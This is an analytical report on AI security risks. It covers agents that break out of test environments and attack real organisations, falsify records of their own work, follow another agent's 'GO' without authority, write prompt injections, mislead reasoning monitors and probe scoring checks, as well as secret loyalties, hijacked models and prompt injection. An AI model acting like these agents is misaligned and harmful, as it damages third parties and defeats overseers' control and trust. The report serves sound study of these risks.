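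Hendrycks and colleagues describe how society could become this dependent. Companies that refuse to use AI fall behind, so others hand it more decisions, and people gradually lose the skills to take over again. Shutting the systems down might eventually be as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. The Gulf attacks caused less disruption than that. According to AWS, most customers in the Emirates got their operations running elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. Customers may find it harder to replace a model if no other developer has one as capable.

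Defenders could also lose a tool that attackers keep. Suppose banks and power companies use a model in one provider's data centres to spot intruders, while the intruders run a stolen or open-weight model on their own machines. An attack on the provider would shut down only the defenders' model. The loss would matter most for work that has to happen within minutes. Finding old software flaws can usually wait a few days, especially since operators of power and water systems sometimes leave their software unrepaired for years. A company could reduce the danger by keeping a weaker model on its own machines as a backup.

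The greatest harm from sabotage would probably be a war that it set off, even if the sabotage itself killed nobody. Barnett and Scher, who prefer an international halt, judge the risk of war to be high in a world where states use sabotage to hold back each other's AI. Such a war could start even if society didn't depend on AI, as long as two governments believed that falling behind would be intolerable.

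### Whether markets protect availability

Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives protect availability well, because an outage immediately costs the provider revenue and damages its relations with customers. This is mostly true of ordinary faults. For instance, AWS divides each region into several zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails.

The attacks in Bahrain damaged more than one availability zone. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage exceeded what its services there are designed to withstand. A company has little commercial reason to prepare for a rare attack that its competitors couldn't survive either. Much of the loss would also fall on people who aren't the company's customers, as with other security failures.

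Customers can protect themselves by signing up with two providers, but this works less well if everyone does it. Suppose one company meets 60% of the demand for AI, and its competitor meets the other 40% and can raise its output by a quarter. If the larger company goes down, the competitor can meet only another 10% of total demand, so half of all demand goes unmet even if every customer has an account with both.

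Customers may also fail to notice model sabotage, because a degraded model still answers every request. They will leave if it becomes much worse than its competitors, but they cannot know how good it would have been without the attack.

Companies might spend more on protection if governments paid for part of it, but experts disagree about whether better protection would make war less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build heavily fortified data centres, because a rival could take them as a sign that a state is seeking dominance. Mazarr wants to disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that an attacker has less to gain from striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. Backups in another region seem the easiest measure to justify on either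 view, because they help hospitals and banks recover without making a bid for superintelligence much harder to stop.

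## Agents that act against their owners

An AI agent's owner gives it the passwords and permissions it needs to work, so unlike a thief or a saboteur, it doesn't first have to get into a developer's systems. If it uses that access for something the owner hasn't authorised, the owner has an insider problem, whether or not a program counts as an adversary.

An owner can record everything an agent does, but in other ways an agent is harder to manage than an employee. It doesn't get tired. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that each of the test runs in which its models broke into other organisations involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An agent also has no career or freedom to lose, so the threat of dismissal or prison doesn't deter it.

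The most important difference is that copies of an agent share its flaws. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each misuses its access once in 10,000 days on average. If the copies fail independently, about one misuses its access each day, and the company can develop a routine for catching it. If one unusual situation triggers the same flaw in every copy, the company may see nothing wrong for 27 years, and then all 10,000 may misuse their access on the same day.

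An outsider can misuse an agent's access by tricking the agent or by taking over the model behind it. The agent can also exceed its authority on its own.

### Why an agent obeys a stranger's text

Prompt injection works because developers train models to follow written instructions, and a stranger's email reaches the model in the same stream of text as the owner's request. Developers label each part of the text with its source and train the model to obey the owner and treat everything else as material to work on. The model mostly learns to do this, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

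A useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, so owners can't solve the problem by telling it to ignore them all. A programmer who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide, which somebody else wrote. An agent that handles the morning's email should probably act on a colleague's request to move a meeting. An agent therefore has to judge who wrote a text, whether that person has the right to ask and whether the owner would agree, and the text often doesn't contain enough information to decide.

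Agents can make the same mistake with messages from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from the break-in of July 2026. An agent seeking to run code on Hugging Face's systems noted in its written reasoning that this was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" on a message board they shared, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation, although the second agent had no authority to give it. No human attacker had planted the message.

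Agents can also write prompt injections. During a July 2026 test of models' hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to leave malicious instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A company whose agents read public code or web pages may therefore face attacks that no person wrote.

A success rate for prompt injection is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a developer's training reduces the rate from 10% to 1% per attempt. An attacker who can send only one email becomes ten times less likely to succeed, but for one who can send 300, the chance of at least one success only falls from near certainty to about 95%, assuming the attempts are independent. Attackers can usually send more emails at almost no cost, so an owner should plan for an attack that eventually works.

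Owners can still limit the damage. An injected instruction can make an agent leak a secret only if the agent reads text from outsiders, can access the secret and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak. For example, a company could have an agent with no tools summarize incoming email, and give only the summaries to a second agent that can access the company's files. This helps, but a summary may still contain the attacker's instruction. The company could also ask a person to approve each risky step, although someone who approves hundreds of requests a day will soon stop reading them.

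### Hijacked models

An attacker who gets access to someone else's AI service can give the model orders directly, without having to trick an agent. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

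The instructions told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request described around 74 tools and included text meant to overcome the model's refusals. In LLMjacking, thieves may just sell the model access they steal, but here the model was supposed to plan and run the attack itself.

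The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most only searched for AI services, tried stolen keys or looked for exposed settings. The decoy recorded the attack instructions without running them, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not how often their tool succeeds with a real model. The researchers said none of the techniques was new, but they worried that combining them in one agent lets less skilled people run a large campaign.

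Hijacking can harm an owner beyond running up the computing bill. The attackers also looked for servers that connect models to tools, and someone who controls such a server might also gain the agent's access to files or databases. Most of the remedies are ordinary, such as requiring a password and limiting how much anyone can spend.

### Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without being tricked or hijacked by an outsider. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, where an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards in its public products. The test was also very hard. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible.

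OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways around both restrictions and set up a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments, and some of those agents passed on parts of their work.

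The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. From 13 July they also targeted OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

The agents had little to gain from the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They concluded from a published description of the test that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

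Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found successful but small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is worrying because owners rely on these records to learn what an agent has done. Other agents wrote that the attack was unethical and left the message board, while some objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data.

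Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt openly describe the limits of their investigation. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand full transcripts but could redact anything that wasn't public. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models for the experiments. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, but the explanation of why hundreds of agents acted as they did is less certain.

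### Other break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that the company's models had broken into three organisations. The models had been instructed to find a flag on a simulated network and told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

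In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target and reached a database with several hundred rows of data from the company's live systems. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, where it stayed for about an hour. The software ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model examined roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

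Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, although an automated search of that size can miss things, as the first search had.

AISI's case is different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance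 had prevented it.

On 24 September 2026, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese revealed another break-in, saying that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June. The service is a public website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the government said the agent hadn't reached any personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

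The Associated Press lists several more cases. Google confirmed that its model Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. The research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently say whose agents they were. Victims may therefore struggle to work out which developer to contact.

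### Whether the companies or the models were at fault

Critics of the industry argue that many of these events resulted from security lapses at the companies, according to the Associated Press. On this view, what followed was unsurprising because the companies had given hacking programs a hard target and an open connection.

Anthropic's models had internet access because of a mistake, and Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if it had isolated the tests as intended. The environments in its cases came from the security company Irregular, which was also running the tests in which Google's and Meta's models got out. Several of the incidents therefore share a supplier, which is a familiar kind of security failure.

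OpenAI also had several warnings. On 12 May, agents began leaving each other messages during training, and an OpenAI team noticed in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI blocked some of their routes and restarted the tests, but says the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

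The tests may have encouraged bad behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a badly written task led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the test's limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it didn't think models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation for its own incidents. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, meaning the fault lay more in the test set-up than in the models' conduct. The models had said they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought they had some reason to believe it.

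In September Anthropic withdrew that view and said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the target was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and had been willing to risk harm to finish its task.

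Opus 4.7 is a simpler case, because it recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run in which the research model had decided to stop, the model continued the attack most of the time, which makes that decision less encouraging than it looked in July.

The best evidence about how models behave comes from giving different models the same opportunity. Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from a point just before Mythos 5 began its attack on the software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays, while three other models attacked in 0% to 13%. This gap suggests that the open connection doesn't fully explain the attack. AISI's original runs also suggest this, although they weren't designed to compare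 models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

The same replays showed that a warning works much better before an attack than during it. When researchers edited the model's notes to warn that it could harm real people, it attacked in 13% of replays instead of 83%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays. Adding explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Anthropic thinks the model's own progress notes convinced it that it was on the right path.

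These cases don't show that the models had plans of their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 stayed focused on its assigned task throughout, according to Infobae. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told of an agent there that "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits because genies in stories grant wishes in ways that the wisher never wanted.

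All these agents were taking a hacking test, which limits how much we can infer from their behaviour about an agent that books flights. But in July 2026 a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, though nobody had asked it to attack anything. According to the Associated Press, its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic arguably shouldn't have let the model fill in forms on live websites, but a sensible employee with the same assignment wouldn't have invented evidence about a murder.

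I think the critics are right about how the agents got out, but wrong if they mean that nothing else needs explaining. A sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but so would a model that stopped at the first good sign that its target was real. OpenAI similarly called the Hugging Face incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### What each explanation would have a developer fix

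If these cases were mainly security lapses, the developers can address them by isolating the test machines, switching on the monitors and telling agents which systems they may attack. These measures are quick to introduce and easy to test. OpenAI found that a model's rate of breaking into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. It also found that its existing monitors, if switched on, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

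If the models' conduct was also at fault, better test environments won't be enough, because developers intend to sell these models, and a customer who wants an agent to deal with suppliers can't cut it off from the outside world. Developers would then have to change how they train agents, check whether the change worked, and perhaps delay a release if it didn't. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them reliably.

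OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. In a simulated version of the Python library incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This suggests that better training might help, but 30% is still more than a company would tolerate from an employee. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in a real network.

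The two kinds of repair also depend on each other. An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on its incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led them to judge that nobody was being harmed. Other monitors, which check and block actions as they happen, caught it. An owner who suspects an agent's conduct should therefore rely more on what the agent does than on how it explains itself.

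Weak security during training can in turn make a model's conduct worse. In a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training rewarded this behaviour, so the company may have taught the model to look for weaknesses by leaving them open. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the model's conduct. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found none. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developers' remedies would address the cause.

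A company that uses agents should first restrict what they can reach, because that helps whichever side of the dispute is right. The dispute matters more when the company later considers lifting those restrictions. If it believes the problem was a misconfigured network, a few months without incident may be enough to reassure it. If it believes the agent tends to explain away evidence, it can conclude from those months only that the agent hasn't yet had a task it couldn't complete by permitted means.

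### What would turn a break-in into a catastrophe

These agents caused a lot of work for security teams but, as far as anyone knows, no lasting disaster. Four conditions would make a similar incident much more dangerous.

Wide privileges increase the harm an agent can do. An agent that can only read public statistics can do little harm, while one with administrator access to a hospital's computers can shut them down by mistake. The harm can also be greater when many copies of an agent fail in the same way, because the copies can share what they find and the owner may have no trustworthy agents left to help respond.

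The third condition is access to the model's weights or to the training of the next model. An agent that copied the weights to outside machines could continue running there after its owner switched off the original. An agent with control over training could change the data or the scores and pass its bad behavior on to its successor. Even an agent with no secret loyalty could do this if it corrupted the scoring program to raise its own score, because the developer would then train the next model to do whatever the corrupted program rewarded.

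The last condition is late discovery, which gives small failures time to grow. The table shows how far each case met the four conditions.

| Condition | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide privileges | Yes: administrator access at Hugging Face and on an OpenAI research cluster | Not at Anthropic, though some agents got far into the victims' systems | No: AISI kept the agents apart from its other systems | No sign of it |
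| Many copies failing alike | Yes: about 700 agents working together | Partly: four separate runs attacked the same company | Partly: 9 of 43 runs of one model | Unclear |
| Access to weights or training | No known theft of weights, but the agents controlled machines used for research | No | No | No sign of it |
| Late discovery | Yes: OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack began and more than two months after the first messages | Yes: about seven months in the January case | No: about three days | The public learned after 14 weeks, but OpenAI may have known earlier |

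The Hugging Face case comes closest to the dangerous combination. The agents took over a cluster that supported the virtual machines in which OpenAI runs its agents' work. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any tampering with a model in training, and the company has since tightened access to its weights. But the agents had spent days looking for ways to fool or alter a scoring program, so they would have had a reason to change the scores in a training run if they had found a way.

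The outcome also depended partly on luck. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't explain why. An agent that a company uses to run its business may have no such end point.

A sceptic could argue that agents like these will never cause a catastrophe, because they pursue nothing beyond the task and stop once they have the flag or the test ends. An agent that sought power for its own sake would be far more dangerous, and nobody found one. This is the best reason for calm about the cases of 2026, but it would weaken if an investigation found an agent that kept its own aim from one task to the next.

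But an agent can do great harm while pursuing an ordinary task. The agents at Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test, and to do so they attacked a company that had nothing to do with it. If their task had been to keep a country's payment system running, and they had treated the engineers trying to shut them down as another obstacle, they could have done far more damage without having any larger goal. The amount of damage would have depended on what the system's owners had allowed the agents to access and how quickly a person could still switch them off.

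## Which failures would matter most

No developer or government can prevent every failure at once, so each has to decide what to work on first. People who have studied AI security disagree about whether to start by guarding the weights, guarding the training methods, looking for hidden tampering, or treating the AI system itself as an insider threat. They mostly agree about what has happened so far, but not about what would follow from a serious failure, for which there is much less evidence.

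### Six points of comparison

The size of the possible harm matters most, but it is easy to exaggerate. Almost any failure can seem to lead to disaster if the explanation leaves out enough steps, so a fair comparison uses the worst outcome that somebody can explain step by step. A failure is also worse if nobody can undo it. Theft of a training method is worse in this respect than damage to a data centre, because the company can rebuild the data centre but the thief will still know the method.

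Discovering a failure quickly matters when an early response would help. An alarm on the first day of the Hugging Face attack could have allowed people to stop the agents before they turned to OpenAI's own network. Quick discovery may not help when a thief copies a file, because the thief may finish before anyone responds.

Attackers also differ in what they still need after a successful attack. Someone who steals a training method needs chips, data and months of work to benefit from it, while someone who blows up an electrical transformer needs nothing more.

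The number of possible attackers matters because a larger group is more likely to include someone reckless. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to tamper with a model, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely to. They don't see criminal groups as leading candidates, because criminals can make more money from stolen weights or extortion.

Finally, extra money does more good where few people are already working on the defence.

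| | Theft of weights | Theft of methods | Hidden tampering | Sabotage | Agents against their owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | A weapon or mass hacking; a sudden shift of power | A faster race with less testing | One party secretly controls vital systems and seizes power | A war between major states | People lose control of AI for good |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | No | Partly: the owner can retrain the model but must review all its work | Mostly, within days to years | Yes, unless the agent has copied itself or altered its successor |
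| Time to discovery | Hours to never | Often never | Unknown | Minutes for an outage, much longer for a subtle fault | Days to months in the 2026 cases |
| What the attacker still needs | Chips and engineers | Chips, data, engineers and time | Wide use of the model in important work | Nothing | A way to keep running once the owner responds |
| Who could do it | States, some insiders, perhaps criminals | States, rivals and insiders; any customer, for distillation | Many people for a simple backdoor, few for a lasting loyalty | States for physical attacks, many others for short outages | Any capable agent with enough access |
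| Attention to the defence | Growing, but incomplete | Probably less than for weights | Little | Good for ordinary faults, poor for attacks | Much more since the summer of 2026 |

No failure is the worst in every row, and adding up the rows wouldn't show which failure matters most, because the importance of one row can depend on another. For example, whether a company can undo a failure hardly matters if the failure does little harm.

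One failure can also lead to another. An agent that acts against its owner might steal the weights or tamper with the next model. A thief with a copy of a model can try thousands of prompt injections on it in private, then use the best one on the original. This is a reason to rank whole chains of events and not just the first failure.

### Multiplying the steps

A rough way to compare such chains is to multiply five chances over a fixed period, such as ten years:

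chance of catastrophe = attempt × success × ability to use the gain × catastrophic use × nobody stops it in time

Each chance assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The table applies the formula to two invented cases, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

| Step | Theft of weights | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt | 1 | 0.3 |
| The attempt succeeds | 0.2 | 0.05 |
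| The attacker can use the gain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The use is catastrophic | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Nobody stops it in time | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | **0.0016** | **0.00168** |

On these numbers, each danger has roughly a 1 in 600 chance of ending in catastrophe. Attempts to give a model a secret loyalty are much rarer than attempts to steal weights and less likely to succeed, but an attacker who goes to that much trouble probably wants something extreme, while a thief of weights may only want to write software more cheaply.

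If the chance that a thief uses the model catastrophically is 0.1 rather than 0.02, the chance of catastrophe from theft rises to 0.008, or 1 in 125. That one change makes theft almost five times as dangerous as the secret loyalty.

It is hard to choose between 0.02 and 0.1 because no one is known to have used a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. There is some evidence about the earlier steps in a theft. States already target AI companies, testers can try to steal a dummy file, and analysts can estimate how many chips a thief has.

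The chance of planting a secret loyalty is similarly uncertain, because nobody has publicly built a model with a broad secret loyalty. If that chance is between 0.01 and 0.2, the final figure is between about 0.0003 and 0.007. The ranking of the two dangers therefore depends mostly on the least certain numbers.

The formula also multiplies errors, so someone who sets all five probabilities at twice their true values gets an answer 32 times too high. And the formula leaves out how bad the catastrophe would be. If a coup with a loyal AI workforce lasted for generations, it might be much worse than a terrible cyberattack with the same probability.

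The formula needs adjusting when no human attacker is behind the agent. The term for the attempt becomes the chance that an agent goes seriously beyond its limits, and the term for the ability to use the gain becomes the chance that the agent can keep going after its owner responds. The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that agents sometimes make such attempts and succeed, but weak evidence about catastrophic use of what they gain.

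### Weights first

The case for guarding the weights first is that whoever steals them gets the result of nearly all the developer's spending on training, without needing to be good at research. Congressman Khanna's fear that a hostile group could use stolen weights to endanger all of humanity fits this view. The April 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Jim Banks also fits it, calling weights "an especially valuable target for the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

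Limiting outgoing data is also an unusually practical defence, because it slows every thief, including an agent trying to copy itself. Even people whose main fear is losing control of AI want this protection. Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, think that stolen weights would spread dangerous abilities and complicate international agreements. A government can't shut down a model if it doesn't know who has copies.

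Free models that catch up within months weaken this case, though less so for models that a developer hasn't released or even announced. In an August 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models. The office also asked how developers will keep such models from escaping, so it evidently doesn't see theft as the only danger.

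### Tampering as the neglected danger

Banerjee and Aarne call secret loyalties "the most severe long-term threat" among the kinds of tampering they examine, because a scheming model would be so hard to detect. Their main complaint is that protecting a model's integrity gets too little attention. Companies can use RAND's security levels as a guide to protecting weights, but when Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026, there was no equivalent for integrity.

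They add that the stakes are rising as governments come to rely on AI. Between August 2022 and August 2023, the number of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from 254 to 657, and their potential value from $269 million to $4.3 billion. Potential value is the most the department might spend, and the figures are three years old, but they show how quickly a careful buyer can start to depend on a new technology.

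A defence against a neglected danger can be worth buying even if that danger isn't the largest. In the invented cases above, halving a thief's chance of success would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.0008, and halving the chance of someone planting a secret loyalty would lower it by 0.00084. If the company has already bought the cheap protections against theft and the next ones cost $100 million, while the first serious audits for tampering cost $10 million, the audits are about ten times better value. Nobody knows the real prices, and the example assumes that audits work, which the published experiments don't establish.

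Tampering could also reach people who never use the model under attack. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models' behaviour may differ in ways ordinary tests miss. Its chairmen compare this to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning from Congress because it was cheap and worked. A developer that wanted influence in another country could give its model away instead of breaking into systems there. The comparison shows how people become dependent, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in these models.

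The case is weakest on the chance of success, because attackers may not yet be able to give an AI system a lasting secret loyalty. A simple backdoor is much easier to plant, but an attacker still has to find a way to cause a catastrophe with it.

### Methods first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned of Chinese infiltration at OpenAI, made the best-known case for guarding developers' research methods in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He thought these secrets were already leaking and needed protection sooner than the weights. His main reason was the race with China.

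Barnett and Scher oppose that race but also want better protection for training methods, an area they consider "likely more neglected than security for AI model weights". They reason that governments can restrict dangerous AI by monitoring large collections of advanced chips, but only while training a dangerous model requires such a collection. To take invented figures, if a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips and inspectors can reliably find any site with more than 20,000, nobody can train one in secret. If three methods leak that each halve the number of chips needed, 12,500 are enough, and inspectors may miss the site even if the weights are well guarded.

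Methods would matter even more if AI systems began to improve AI without needing new chips. Barnett and Scher note that research secrets might be very important in such a "software only intelligence explosion". A rival with both the best research model and the leader's unpublished methods could start the process from the same point as the leader.

Whether protection would slow a rival much depends on where the rival's ideas come from. The House committee finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, a practice known as distillation. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, agrees that distillation helps but says several other legitimate and illegitimate factors are at least as important. Chinese researchers are innovative, she adds, and American companies are also vulnerable to intrusions and insiders. If she is right,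 the United States would still face a strong competitor even with perfect secrecy, and stopping distillation alone would leave the more valuable secrets exposed.

### The AI system as the insider

Barnett and Scher most fear losing control of AI, which could happen without any theft. They expect companies to build AI far more capable than people while having "little to no understanding of how these systems function". They call loss of control the "default" outcome of building such AI soon, and think it would probably lead to human extinction.

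They don't present this mainly as a security problem. They use the phrase "a form of insider threat" only in brackets, in a question about which security measures would reduce the risk from misaligned systems (systems whose goals conflict with their developers' goals). But the comparison fits their argument, because such a system could be doing the company's research while hiding its goals.

On this view, keeping thieves out doesn't remove the largest danger, because a well-guarded system can still be dangerous to the people guarding it. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four possible futures as low, medium or high. In one of them, the US government takes control of AI development, protects it closely and races for superiority. They rate the risk of misuse there as low, because terrorists can't get the models, but the risk of losing control as high. These ratings are their own judgement.

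The agents of 2026 broke into other organisations without anyone telling them to, which supports part of this argument. The rest depends on what happens when models become much more capable. Someone who expects developers to learn how to give models the right goals, or expects progress to be slow, can accept all the evidence from 2026 and still rank theft or tampering higher.

### What they disagree about

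The four views concern different kinds of things. Weights and methods are assets, tampering is something an attacker does, and an agent is a possible attacker. A developer could therefore agree with parts of all four. For example, one who thinks agents are the most dangerous attackers may also think the weights are the most important asset to protect from them.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. If AI systems are still a decade away from doing most AI research, secret loyalties passed from one model to the next and agents that redesign their successors are distant problems. Theft matters now because a spy or a hacker can already use a stolen model. If AI systems take over most research within two years, the other three dangers will become urgent before anyone has built good defences.

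Whether stolen weights or stolen methods would matter more depends on how long a copied model stays valuable and what the thief lacks. A state with plenty of chips but mediocre methods would gain more from stealing methods. A group with a few dozen chips couldn't train a leading model even with the best methods, but it could run a stolen one. So someone who mainly fears rival states has more reason to protect methods, while someone who mainly fears small groups has more reason to protect weights.

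The tampering view depends heavily on whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty in a model when they don't know whom it serves or when it appears. If reliable audits arrive soon, the danger will shrink for every model that is audited. The fear that an AI system could act as an insider depends on whether ordinary training can produce a model that hides aims nobody gave it. An audit that catches planted aims might miss these unplanned ones, because the auditors would have no list of likely beneficiaries.

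Some of the disagreement is about values, so better evidence about thefts wouldn't bring everyone to the same ranking. An American official may regard losing the lead to China as a catastrophe in itself. Barnett and Scher regard an American victory in the race as extremely dangerous too, because the winner could lose control of its AI or abuse it.

### What the experts in one survey chose

Gekker and colleagues asked experts which projects would do most for AI security. They invited 30 people to be interviewed, held five interviews, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the people and organisations already working on it.

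The researchers then converted the importance ratings to a steeper scale, on which 1 to 5 became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and took the average. They calculated cost-effectiveness like this:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

For example, a project with an importance of 40, an effort of 4 and nine existing efforts scores 1. A project with an importance of only 8, an effort of 2 and no existing efforts scores 4. The table shows the top five projects on each list.

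| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states | A public collection of AI security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Better sharing of threats and incidents | Specifications for the most demanding red-teaming |
| 3 | Rules and permissions for what agents can do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing to protect weights, code and data in use | A way to manage the risks of agents |
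| 5 | Research on AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of an AI system attacking its host |

The exact order means little. The top three projects on the importance list scored 46.89, 46.75 and 46.00. On the steeper scale, changing a single rating from 5 to 4 removes 90 points from the total, which lowers the average by at least six points when there are 14 or fewer raters. If one person had given the deterrence strategy a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen from first place to fifth or lower. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may exaggerate extreme ratings and that small groups are sensitive to individual opinions. They also recruited mainly through professional networks.

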